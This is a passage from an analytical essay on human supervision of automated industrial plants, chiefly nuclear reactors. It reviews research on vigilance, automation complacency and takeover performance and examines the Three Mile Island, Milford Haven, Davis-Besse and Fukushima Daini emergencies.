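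### The operator as a different kind of protection

Even a weakened operator may be worth having. When the NRC staff considered reactors that might run without operators, one of their concerns was losing a "diverse means of defense-in-depth". Diversity matters because similar devices can fail together. Two computers running the same program will make the same mistake, but a person may not. An operator who catches only a few faults still adds protection if the machines miss those faults.

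The protection this adds depends on whether the operator's information is independent of the machine's. In the advanced designs that Morrow and Hughes Green describe, operators depend entirely on digital displays, so false data that makes the protection system err could also mislead the operator. Separate instruments would help, and Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the displays of the main readings directly instead of generating them by software.

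The NRC has since decided that the additional layers of protection need not include a person. Under its 2026 rule for advanced reactors (eCFR, *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*), assessments of a self-reliant plant must identify no important human action needed for adequate defence in depth, so the designer must provide enough layers without relying on the operator. This resolves the concern about having too few layers, but an unforeseen fault could still defeat all the engineered layers together.

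### Faults that nobody foresaw

That possibility is the most serious objection to step 5, because it suggests that no plant can do without a supervisor. The IAEA group argued that plants "cannot be made perfect", since engineers can analyse and predict the behaviour of equipment and people only up to a point. It expected operators to remain for the foreseeable future to manage the unexpected. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that machines cope badly with surprises because they have proper responses only to the inputs their designers defined. Given any other input, a machine may do nothing, fall back on a default state, or misinterpret the input and end up in a state that nobody anticipated. Hollnagel and Dekker were writing about inputs from human users, but an unexpected combination of sensor readings can cause the same problems.

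An operator is not well prepared for an unforeseen fault either. Nobody can have trained for it, and the operator may be out of practice and have little time. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers but are less effective under time pressure. The best person for such a problem may therefore be an expert the owner calls in, provided the plant stays safe until the expert arrives. A plant's grace period is the time it can stay safe after a fault without human action.

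A designer can limit the harm from faults without foreseeing every one. The NRC staff consider limiting the size of the hazard the most reliable way to ensure safety, because it works whether the trouble starts with broken equipment, a design mistake, bad maintenance or sabotage. A machine that falls back on a default state does no harm if that state is safe. The IAEA group itself advised designers to make systems fail-safe wherever possible, and reliable enough that operators need not step in when the automation fails.

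These replies are most convincing for small, simple plants. Dickerson and colleagues observe that complete automation is very rarely both necessary and achievable. The objection still largely holds for a large reactor because of its decay heat.

### Watching when nothing needs doing

Lew, Boring and Ulrich (2022), in *Envisioning 21st Century Mixed-Initiative Operations for Energy Systems*, consider it misguided to have people keep constant watch, even as a precaution, once microreactors have shown that they can run hands-free with minimal oversight. In their view, an operator in a control room that requires no action 99.9 percent of the time provides only superficial vigilance. They would judge the arrangement by how well the whole system performs, not by how closely the operator follows it. They compare the operator's job to that of a computer system administrator, who is responsible for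 keeping the machines available but does not spend the day watching them.

The 99.9 percent figure is an illustration, not a measurement. Taken literally, it would leave almost nine hours a year in which somebody has to act. An administrator can often repair a computer after it has failed, but the comparison holds for a reactor only if its grace period is long enough for someone to respond.

Lew and colleagues accordingly limit their proposal to small reactors with passive safety and a much lower risk of meltdown. People might monitor these reactors remotely as a fleet, with the ability to shut each one down locally. They think gigawatt-scale plants will still need a high degree of human vigilance. But their complaint about superficial vigilance also applies to a large plant if it runs for months without anyone having to intervene, because people don't become better at keeping watch when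 the consequences of failure are more severe.

### Who would leave and who would stay

Supervision is only one of the five needs that Bibby and colleagues listed. The stopgap argument concerns the person on shift who watches a running plant to step in when it fails. It is no reason to dismiss the technician who replaces a worn pump, because that technician has real work and stays in practice by doing it. The plant also still needs engineers to improve it, managers to decide what it should produce and someone to take responsibility when it causes harm.

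People arguing about the operator's future often blur this distinction. The IAEA group used "operator" for all staff involved in operating, maintaining, testing and overseeing a plant. Its prediction that operators will remain is therefore much easier to defend than a claim that somebody must always watch the panels.

Maintenance may matter more without a supervisor. Dickerson and colleagues point out that passive cooling can fail because someone left a bypass valve closed or reinstalled a part incorrectly. A supervisor might notice the effect in time. Without one, the owner has to catch such mistakes by inspection, or the designer has to make them harmless. For self-reliant plants, the eCFR text requires safety features that no credible human error can disable.

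In existing plants, one person often has several of these roles. The supervisor in a reactor's control room oversees the monitoring and also decides which backup equipment counts as available. If the owner ends the monitoring, someone else has to make that decision.

Under the NRC's new rule, people also remain responsible for plants that do not need their help in an accident. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, self-reliant plants will have "generally licensed reactor operators" in place of individually licensed ones. People can be responsible for a machine without watching it continuously, as the owner of a lift is, but they need enough information, authority and practice to act when they have to. Bainbridge complained that monitoring gave operators responsibility without any chance to acquire or keep the skills they needed.

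## How well people monitor automation and take over from it

The stopgap argument depends on the claim that people who mostly watch become worse at noticing and handling faults. Bainbridge reached that claim largely by reasoning, and psychologists have since tested it. In most of their experiments, students did simple tasks on a desktop computer, and the results usually supported the claim. In a few, professional crews worked in realistic simulated control rooms, and the expected harm mostly did not appear.

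An operator may miss a fault, notice it but take too long to work out what is happening, or understand it but have forgotten what to do. Attention can lapse within an hour, but skill fades over months or years, so researchers can learn little about skill loss from an experiment that lasts an afternoon.

### Keeping watch

In the 1940s the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study lapses of attention in its radar operators. Shalev recounts in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* that Mackworth wanted to find the best length of shift for a job that looked easy but was hard to keep up. In his test, observers watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and had to report the occasional double step. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent within half an hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

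Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. They have since found it in tasks modelled on semi-automated trains, computer security and industrial process control. In the late 1970s, researchers working for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, had 52 people watch a mock-up of a highly automated air traffic display for two hours. The display always showed 16 targets, and ten times every half hour its characters changed in a way the observers had to report. The observers took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

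The decline is well established, but Mackworth's figures don't support Bainbridge's stronger remark that nobody can keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour. His observers became less accurate but not useless. On the other hand, the FAA's observers had something to find every three minutes on average, but a plant operator may wait weeks for a serious fault.

In these tests, only the observer could detect the signal. A control room has alarms for most faults, so the vigilance decrement matters mainly for slow drifts that stay inside the alarm limits and for faults that have no alarm.

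### Relying on automation that usually works

An alarm changes the operator's job from finding faults to catching those that the alarm misses. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people do this. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer in four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine detected only some of the malfunctions, and the participants had to notice the rest.

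For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its misses. The researchers called this complacency, meaning that people check a machine less than they should because it has been behaving as they expect. The constant group included people whose routine had a low detection rate, so the routine's consistency seems to have mattered more than its quality.

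When the participants had nothing to do except monitor, they caught the failures very efficiently over half an hour, however reliable the routine was. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on how people divided their attention. That is only mildly reassuring about plant operators, who also run tests, track out-of-service equipment and answer the telephone.

The experiment probably understates the problem in another respect. People tend to miss the first failure of an automatic aid and do better with later ones, because after the first they know to check. Most laboratory studies include several failures in one session, whereas good industrial automation may run for years without one, so how operators handle the first failure matters most.

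### Taking over

To take over from automation, an operator must notice that something is wrong and have situation awareness, an up-to-date mental picture of the plant. An operator who has only been watching may have to build that picture after the failure. Researchers call the resulting delay or error the out-of-the-loop problem.

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules. They varied how much of the decision it left to the person. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control over the decisions coped better, which led many designers to favour a moderate level of automation.

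Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis in which three of them combined 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation (the "DOA" of the title). At a higher degree, the machine does more of the analysing, deciding and acting. They expected more automation to help while it worked and to do more damage when it failed. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

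Few of the original studies reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each study, counting only statistically significant differences. They then calculated the correlation between the ranking by performance and the ranking by automation. A correlation of +1 means performance always improved as automation increased, and −1 means it always declined.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
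|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages are in the expected direction, but they measure only how consistently people got better or worse, not by how much. Five of the nine takeover experiments found a loss.

The loss appeared far greater when automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing or carrying out actions. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90. The analysts concluded that people who still choose the actions stay better prepared to take over. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it so far, because only two of the six such experiments measured takeover, and both came from a team that included two of the analysts.

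### The dispute about real control rooms

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) examines whether the effect extends to experts by analysing how licensed nuclear crews performed in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole plant. Skraaning works at the IFE, a Norwegian institute that has three such simulators and brings in professional crews to operate them.

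The experiment used a computerised procedure system to help crews follow a written procedure for testing the plant's pressure relief valves. The system had four settings, from fully manual to highly automated, and each crew used all of them in random order. During the test, which took about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 small pilot valves. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew then had to handle a further disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, followed by an automatic reactor trip. Both events made the relief valves operate again, and the plant lost coolant through the stuck relief valve unless somebody closed a separate block valve.

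More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or lower their workload. Their situation awareness improved, although it was expected to decline.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself and here a valve had failed. A procedure system that keeps working might well help a crew to manage a broken valve. They added that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures. With eight crews, it might also have had too little statistical power to detect a real effect.

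Their strongest objection is to the awareness measure. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The reported improvement in awareness is therefore weaker evidence than the finding of no harm to performance.

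In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. To answer the complaint about statistical power, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. This gave them a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, and they still found no effect on response time or task performance. They could have missed a smaller loss, but probably not a large one.

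In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they use three aviation events to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. Automation in service often does what its designers intended but depends on a faulty sensor or broken equipment, like the feedwater loop that overfilled a steam generator on the Trojan simulator. Under this broader definition, the stuck valve counts as an automation failure because it kept the automated procedure from going on to its next step.

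This answers the point about definitions, but the evidence is still limited. The procedure system stopped when it could not continue, which alerted the crew to a problem. The experiment therefore shows that licensed crews can take over from automation that halts at a visible fault. It is much weaker evidence that they can take over from automation that keeps running while giving them a false picture.

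The operators were less comfortable than their performance suggests. As the automation increased, they reported poorer cooperation with it and more difficulty staying in the loop. These effects were strong. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), an earlier presentation of the same work, the degree of automation accounts for about two-fifths of the variation in cooperation ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that some operators simply disliked unfamiliar equipment. Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserve more weight because they bear directly on the disputed question. The crews may well have sensed a risk that this fault did not expose.

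### Why students and crews might differ

Expertise is the obvious explanation, because a licensed operator has years of training and a written procedure to fall back on when the automation stops, while a student has spent only a few hours learning the task. But the meta-analysis could hardly test this, since only four of its experiments had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning list those four in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, and the table adds their own.

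| Participants | While the automation worked | After a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their speciality | Worse with more automation | No result | No effect |
| Military personnel on a futuristic task | No effect | No result | No effect |
| Air traffic controllers | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Airline pilots | Better with more automation | No result | No result |
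| Licensed nuclear crews | Not measured | No effect | Better with more automation |

Only the controllers and the nuclear crews had to cope with a failure, and more automation harmed neither group's performance, so neither experiment supports the lumberjack effect. These two experiments are the only evidence in this table about experts taking over, and they are too few to show that experts are immune to the effect.

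Teamwork may help too, because one member of a crew can notice what another misses. The 2018 presentation describes a separate experiment on a French simulator in which people worked alone. Automated procedures made their routine work more efficient and again had no effect on how they handled failures. This is only weak evidence against teamwork as the whole explanation, because the participants did not have to use the automated procedures. Most of them were engineers, according to one slide, but a later slide lists them as licensed operators.

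An exploratory study in 2009 came closest to testing a highly automated plant. The automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the records for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

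It is hard to say how automated a working plant is, because interlocks, control loops, automatic sequences and protection systems all act at once, and the amount of manual work depends on what has gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to calculate the degree of automation in six realistic scenarios from a 1998 experiment and found that they could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula. If researchers cannot rank real situations by degree of automation, a law about more and less automation will be hard to test in a plant.

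The simulator experiments were also unrealistic because the crews knew that something would go wrong within the hour, and in the valve scenario they were busy almost throughout. The dispute is therefore about whether automation makes a busy, alert crew worse at taking over, and neither side has tested a crew that has watched a plant run normally for months.

### Losing the skill

The takeover experiments last only an hour or two, and people don't forget how to do a job in that time, so the experiments can't measure loss of skill. Evidence about skill loss has to come from people who have gone without practice.

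Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined such measurements in a 1998 review. After more than a year without practice, people performed about 1.4 standard deviations below the level they had reached in training, which would put an average trainee in roughly the bottom tenth of the original class. Skill at mental tasks declined more than skill at physical ones.

Airline pilots show a similar difference. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. Their hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even in pilots who said they rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge had expected both manual and mental skills to suffer, and in these pilots the mental skills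 suffered more.

The same is probably true of plant operators, who need diagnostic skill more than manual skill. An operator who throttles a pump after a trip must first realise that the coolant is getting too cold, and why, before turning a control by the right amount.

Simulator training gives operators practice that an automated plant does not. It can also let them experience automation failures, which seems valuable because people check more carefully after a first failure. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis trained people this way, so their results may exaggerate the danger for crews whose instructors regularly simulate automation failures.

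Training on a specific fault has limits, however. The nuclear crews met the stuck relief valve repeatedly, yet some never discovered that they could close the block valve. The others differed in how soon they used this solution and whether they used it again when the surrounding disturbance changed. Skraaning and Jamieson suspect that training based on following procedures may prepare crews poorly for faults that they have to reason about. These experiments did not follow operators from one training session to the next, so they provide no estimate of how quickly a crew's ability to diagnose faults declines or how often it needs refreshing.

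### Drivers who watch a car drive itself

Partly automated cars have made the same job common outside industry. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025) ran a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies had disagreed. Some found that automation left drivers with an unsuitable mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road, but others did not.

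Safety drivers in test vehicles are paid to monitor the automation and take over when needed. In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at a mobile phone, and it criticised the company for doing too little about complacency. The crash shows that a trained, paid monitor can stop watching, but we can't tell from a single case how often that happens.

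The driving evidence is relevant to whether people keep watching, since drivers and operators both monitor machines they rarely have to correct. It is less useful for predicting how well a plant crew will take over, because a driver may have a second or two and nobody to consult, whereas a crew often has minutes, alarms and a written procedure. The failures in driving experiments also differ from those in plants. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving experiments in 2024 and found only two in which the trouble began in the wider system that the automation relied on, such as its sensors. Most used unexpected behaviour or a sudden request to take over.

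### What the usual remedies achieve

Rest works well against the vigilance decrement. Mackworth found that observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour off did not decline, and that a telephone message in the middle of a session restored performance. A control room with several operators could rotate the duty similarly. But an operator who has just arrived at a panel needs time to build a picture of the plant, and may be alert but poorly informed for much of a half-hour watch.

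Alarms relieve people of watching for the faults they detect, but people still have to catch the faults that alarms miss. The complacency experiment suggests that alarms can make people worse at this, since the automated routine that participants stopped checking was in effect an alarm. A second, independent alarm might catch more of the missed faults than an operator who has come to trust the first.

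Owners sometimes give operators other work to keep them awake. This is risky, because extra tasks made people miss failures in the 1993 experiment. Work that makes the operator examine the plant, such as testing a backup pump, should interfere less with monitoring than paperwork does, although the experiment did not compare different kinds of task.

Another proposal is for the automation to hand work back from time to time. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports a test with 30 people who controlled a simulated process while watching a gauge. The automation ran for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 percent of the time, and the person worked by hand for the rest. The proportion of time under automation affected how hard people felt they were working and how well they watched the gauge. It had little effect on their situation awareness or their performance on the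 main task, both of which depended more on how the work was shared while the automation was on.

Leaving people a decision looks more promising. In the simulated combat flight described in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified the target. In one condition it also released the weapon, and in the other the pilot did. Pilots who kept that decision responded faster to a separate monitoring task. This agrees with the meta-analysis's finding about automation that chooses actions. Doing the same in a plant would mean deliberately leaving some decisions unautomated, and the operator would have to make them often enough to stay involved.

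The evidence on better displays is the least settled. Some reviews conclude that displays showing the automation's reasoning improve both awareness and recovery from failures. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from clearer displays, but it reported having too few studies to rule one out.

### What carries over to a plant crew

The NRC has tried to measure how far results from novices apply to operators. It ran three large experiments in which novices performed common control-room tasks, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. According to the NRC, the fourth supported the findings of the others. This gives some support for using novices in experiments on routine tasks such as checking a reading, which they can learn to do much as operators do. Taking over from failed automation depends far more on knowing the plant, so results from novices are a poorer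 guide to how operators would perform.

Complacency is probably the laboratory finding that transfers best to plants. It arises when people divide their attention between a dependable machine and other work, as operators do on every shift. It threatens one of their main duties, confirming that automatic equipment has done its job. The vigilance decrement should transfer too, but its harm is limited to faults that don't set off an alarm. Operators also seem likely to share the pilots' difficulties with diagnosis, especially where they rehearse set procedures more than they practise working out unfamiliar faults.

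Designers should be most careful about applying the finding that people take over from automation slowly or clumsily. It has been seen in students but so far not in licensed crews facing a visible fault. An owner therefore has some reason to trust a crew to take over when the automation visibly stops and the plant allows several minutes to respond, but much less reason to trust the same crew to notice automation doing the wrong thing without any obvious sign. Simulator studies could test this by hiding the failure, but it would still be hard to reproduce a night shift on which nobody expects anything to happen.

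## What operators have done in plant emergencies

Two of the best-documented reactor emergencies began on quiet night shifts. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew cut back the emergency cooling and the reactor was wrecked. At Davis-Besse in 1985, the crew lost all the water supply to the steam generators but restored it within minutes. Supervision also failed in the 1994 explosion at the Milford Haven refinery, while operators saved the Fukushima Daini nuclear plant after the 2011 tsunami.

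The same questions apply to all four cases. Would the plant have been safer if nobody had been able to intervene? Would better automation have made the help unnecessary? Did the help come from someone watching the plant, or from people the owner could have called in?

### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurized water reactor. It was running at 97 percent power when its feedwater pumps stopped, just after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), a panel of twelve appointed by President Carter, reconstructed what followed:

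| Time after the pumps stopped | Equipment | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The turbine has shut down, a relief valve on the pressurizer has opened, and the reactor trips | |
| 13 to 14 seconds | The relief valve fails to close | See the emergency feedwater pumps running, but miss two lights showing closed valves in their pipes |
| 2 minutes | Falling pressure starts the emergency injection, about 1,000 gallons a minute | See the pressurizer level rising |
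| 4 to 5 minutes | | Stop one injection pump and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5 to 6 minutes | The coolant begins to boil | Start draining water from the primary circuit |
| 8 minutes | | Open the closed feedwater valves |
| 1 hour 14 minutes | The main coolant pumps shake because they are pumping steam with the water | Stop two pumps, and the other two 27 minutes later |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | The leak stops | Close the block valve behind the relief valve |
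| 4 hours 26 minutes | Water begins to cover the core again, which takes about two hours | Restart the injection and keep it running |

Two indications misled the crew. A panel light showed that the electric power holding the relief valve open had gone off, and they took this to mean the valve had shut. The pressurizer level misled them more seriously. A high level normally means that the circuit has plenty of water, but steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the reactor emptied. Their instructors had taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because the pressure then becomes hard to control. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the flow, told the Commission he had thought the injection "excessive".

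More than a third of the coolant escaped, and as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered. The containment building held most of the radioactivity. The President's Commission expected few or no deaths from cancer and estimated the cost at one to two billion dollars.

The Commission agreed with other investigators that the event would have been minor if the crew had left the injection on. The plant would therefore have been safer that morning if nobody had been able to touch the controls. But it still needed someone to open the emergency feedwater valves, which somebody had closed, probably during a test two days earlier. Full injection with the relief valve open would probably have cooled the core until then, but only while the water lasted.

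Fairly simple equipment could have prevented the mistake. The control room displayed the coolant's pressure and temperature, but no instrument combined them to show that the coolant was boiling. A device that closed the block valve when the pressure fell too far would have stopped the leak even if no one understood what was happening.

Witnesses disagreed about who thought of closing the block valve. The manufacturer's site representative, Leland Rogers, recalled asking about it on a conference call shortly after 6 a.m. Frederick credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but he also testified that the crew had run out of other ideas. In two of these three versions, the idea came from someone who had not been working at the panels overnight.

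### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disrupted several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Most of them shut down, but the staff kept the cracking unit running. This unit breaks heavy oil into lighter products, which distillation columns then separate. The outlet valve of one column stuck shut while the control system showed it as open.

Liquid kept flowing into the column until it was full, then spilled through the relief valves into the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A drum meant to catch the liquid overfilled, and a corroded pipe leading from it broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded in the early afternoon, injuring 26 people, none of them seriously.

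In the last eleven minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read them, let alone decide which of them matter. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), also criticises the screens for giving no overview of the process. An operator could see that many things were wrong without seeing that liquid was entering the column and not leaving it.

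Removing the operators would not have saved the Milford Haven plant. Its control system was working from a false valve position and would have kept filling the column, whereas at Three Mile Island the automation had started the right action. Milford Haven needed an automatic trip to stop the feed when the column was too full. The refinery had also removed some automation by modifying the drum so that it no longer emptied quickly by itself, and HSE found that nobody had assessed the consequences.

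The operators contributed to the explosion by trying to keep the unit running when, in HSE's judgement, they should have shut it down. A refinery loses money whenever it stops, so an owner might prefer not to leave this decision to people under pressure. The storm had passed hours before the explosion, leaving time to call in an engineer. Someone with no alarms to answer might have compared the flows in and out of the column and found the blockage.

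### Davis-Besse

Babcock & Wilcox manufactured both the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio and Three Mile Island's. Davis-Besse's steam generators can boil dry in as little as five minutes, while a common design rule allows operators half an hour. The NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985) reconstructs the emergency from plant records and interviews.

At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the two main feedwater pumps ran too fast and tripped. The crew tried to compensate, but the reactor tripped on high pressure 30 seconds later. Valves in both main steam pipes then closed when they should have stayed open, cutting off the steam that drove the other main pump. The alarm that the crew expected for such a closure did not light. The shift supervisor discovered the closure when he heard the safety valves open a second time and searched the panels for a reason.

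By 1:41 the water in the steam generators was low enough for the auxiliary feedwater to start automatically. The operator had been trained to start a system by hand if he expected it to start by itself, so he went to a back panel and pressed two buttons, but they were the wrong pair. They signalled a broken steam pipe at both steam generators, and the protection system responded as designed by shutting off the auxiliary feedwater to both. The automatic signal for one of the two auxiliary pumps had arrived four seconds before his mistake and the signal for the other came five seconds after it, but the false signal had priority.

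Both auxiliary pumps then ran too fast and tripped. The supervisor corrected the buttons after about a minute, but the two valves that the false signal had closed failed to reopen. By 1:44 the crew had no way to get water into the steam generators from the control room.

Equipment operators ran to locked rooms deep in the plant, one throwing the keys ahead to another. Two of them opened the valves in about three and a half minutes. The assistant shift supervisor started an idle electric pump by opening four valves and replacing its fuses, which took him about four minutes and had taken others 15 to 20 in practice. The pump was delivering water by 1:52. Two operators struggled to restart the auxiliary pumps, which neither had done before, until a more experienced colleague arrived and used a valve wrench. Both pumps were working by 1:55. The plant had been without feedwater for nearly 12 minutes,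 but the crew prevented major damage.

During those minutes the relief valve stuck open, as it had at Three Mile Island. The owner had since installed an acoustic monitor to detect this fault, but the operator didn't look at it. He judged from the pressurizer level that the valve was shut. When the pressure kept falling, he closed the block valve as a precaution, which stopped a leak he didn't know about.

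This rescue is weaker evidence for operators than it first appears. The false signal closed the valves that then failed to open. It also made each auxiliary pump draw steam from the opposite steam generator, which may have contributed to the overspeed trips. If the operator had left the buttons alone, the automatic signals might have restored the water within about a minute. But the pumps might have failed anyway, and a plant without operators would then have had no way to recover. The NRC investigators also pointed out that the mistake would have had no significant consequences if the equipment had worked. The owner's study, *Root cause analysis of the June 9, 1985, Davis-Besse event*, also reports that design deficiencies and equipment failures multiplied the mistake's effect.

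Better equipment could have made the rescue unnecessary. Until January 1985, operators could start the electric pump with a single switch in the control room. The owner disabled the pump because its pipes ran through both auxiliary pump rooms, where a break could have been dangerous. The NRC's *Issue 122* later listed weaknesses to be fixed, including valves that could fail shut together and pumps that were hard to restart. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), an American campaign group, also blames the plant's managers. Both main pumps had malfunctioned a week before the emergency, and the managers restarted the plant with extra instruments on the pumps instead of repairing them first.

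The people who restored the water were on shift, but most of them were not watching the panels. They still had to be nearby. The shift's technical advisor was asleep half a mile from the plant and reached the control room after about 15 minutes, when the electric pump was already starting.

### Fukushima Daini

Fukushima Daini is a few miles south of Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese plant where three reactors melted down in March 2011. All four of Daini's reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck on 11 March. The tsunami then disabled most of the seawater pumps that carried away the reactors' decay heat. Enough equipment survived at Unit 3 to cool that reactor. One off-site power line also survived, so the crews still had working instruments, unlike most of their colleagues at Daiichi.

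These are boiling water reactors, which can release steam into a large pool of water beneath the reactor. The operators used steam-driven pumps to keep the cores covered with water and let the steam condense in the pools. Without seawater cooling, the pools at Units 1, 2 and 4 grew steadily hotter and reached 100°C on the morning of 12 March. A pool that hot no longer condenses steam well, so the pressure in the containment rises. According to the log kept by TEPCO, the plant's owner, the staff spent much of that day preparing a pipe to vent the containment.

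To restart the cooling, they had to bring electricity to the pumps. According to *The Heroic Mission to Save Fukushima Daini*, the site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, rejected a quicker plan because it risked overloading the cooling system at Unit 3. He chose instead to bring power from a waste-processing building about 800 metres away. About 200 employees and contractors laid nine kilometres of cable, weighing about 45 tonnes, in 30 hours. The job would normally take 20 people a month with construction machinery. TEPCO recorded that a seawater pump started at one reactor at 20:17 on 13 March. All four reactors were cold and stable by 15 March.

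If nobody had been able to intervene, three of the reactors would probably have been badly damaged. A better automatic controller would not have helped, because it could not lay a cable or dry out a motor. The alternatives to relying on these workers were watertight pump rooms, pumps on higher ground, or reactors that passive systems could cool for days, and designers would have had to choose one of these years earlier.

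The control-room crews kept the reactors stable through the first night, but they were working continuously rather than waiting for something to go wrong. The people who restored the cooling had two days to do it, so many of them could have come from elsewhere. Daini therefore supports the IAEA group's view that a plant needs people to handle the unexpected, but it does not show that they have to be watching the plant beforehand.

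### When intervention helps and when it harms

In both reactor accidents involving operator error, the operator overrode protection already working or about to start. In most of the successful interventions, operators supplied something the automation could no longer provide. A designer might therefore make it easy for people to add cooling and hard for them to remove it. The Westinghouse plant's one-minute block on interrupting the emergency sequence follows this idea, but it would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the injection after it had run for more than two minutes.

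A permanent lock would cause other trouble. The Davis-Besse crew had to reduce the feedwater soon after restoring it because it was cooling the reactor too fast. A lock that released only when the coolant was safely below its boiling point would suit both cases better. It would probably have stopped Frederick from cutting the flow at Three Mile Island, since the water there began to boil about a minute after he did so.

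Before 1979, regulators had paid little attention to the harm operators could do. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the President's Commission that people in his field had thought of the operator as "a force for good". An analysis that ignored the operator therefore seemed cautious, but it is cautious only if operators never make matters worse.

A simple calculation takes both possibilities into account. Suppose the automation fails in a fraction *f* of emergencies and the crew rescues the plant in a fraction *r* of those. In the remaining emergencies the automation would have coped alone, but the crew spoils its work in a fraction *h* of them. The crew makes the plant safer only if

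*f* × *r* > (1 − *f*) × *h*

If the automation fails once in a hundred emergencies and the crew rescues half of those, the crew does more good than harm only if it spoils fewer than about one in 200 of the emergencies the automation would have handled. If better equipment reduces the failures to one in a thousand, the limit falls to about one in 2,000. These numbers are invented, but in general better automation needs more careful supervisors, and the experiments on monitoring give little reason to expect that supervisors will be more careful.

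An owner can also reduce *h* without dismissing anyone, by limiting what the crew can switch off. This would keep most of the benefit seen at Davis-Besse and Daini, where people repaired and connected equipment. The cases show more benefit from that work than from the work of operators at the panel. Even so, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse noticed the closed steam valves without an alarm, and the equipment operators could act in minutes because they worked in the building and knew where the valves were. A team called in from another site might have needed longer just to find them.

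### What four cases cannot show

Investigators study accidents, so they see few of the occasions when an operator put something right. One such occasion came at Davis-Besse in September 1977, eight years before its 1985 feedwater failure. Mike Derivan writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* as the shift supervisor on duty that day. The event began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident would 18 months later, with a loss of feedwater and a relief valve that stayed open. According to BTW Media, the crew also interrupted the emergency injection but then closed the block valve, and the core was undamaged.

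This event is hard to place on either side of the comparison, because the crew made the same mistake as the one at Three Mile Island and then corrected it. They also had an easier task, because their reactor had been running at low power and gave off much less decay heat. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox saw the danger and wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions. The President's Commission found that he wrote it 13 months before Three Mile Island and that no new instructions resulted. When two crews at different plants make the same mistake, their training and instruments are more likely to be at fault than the individuals.

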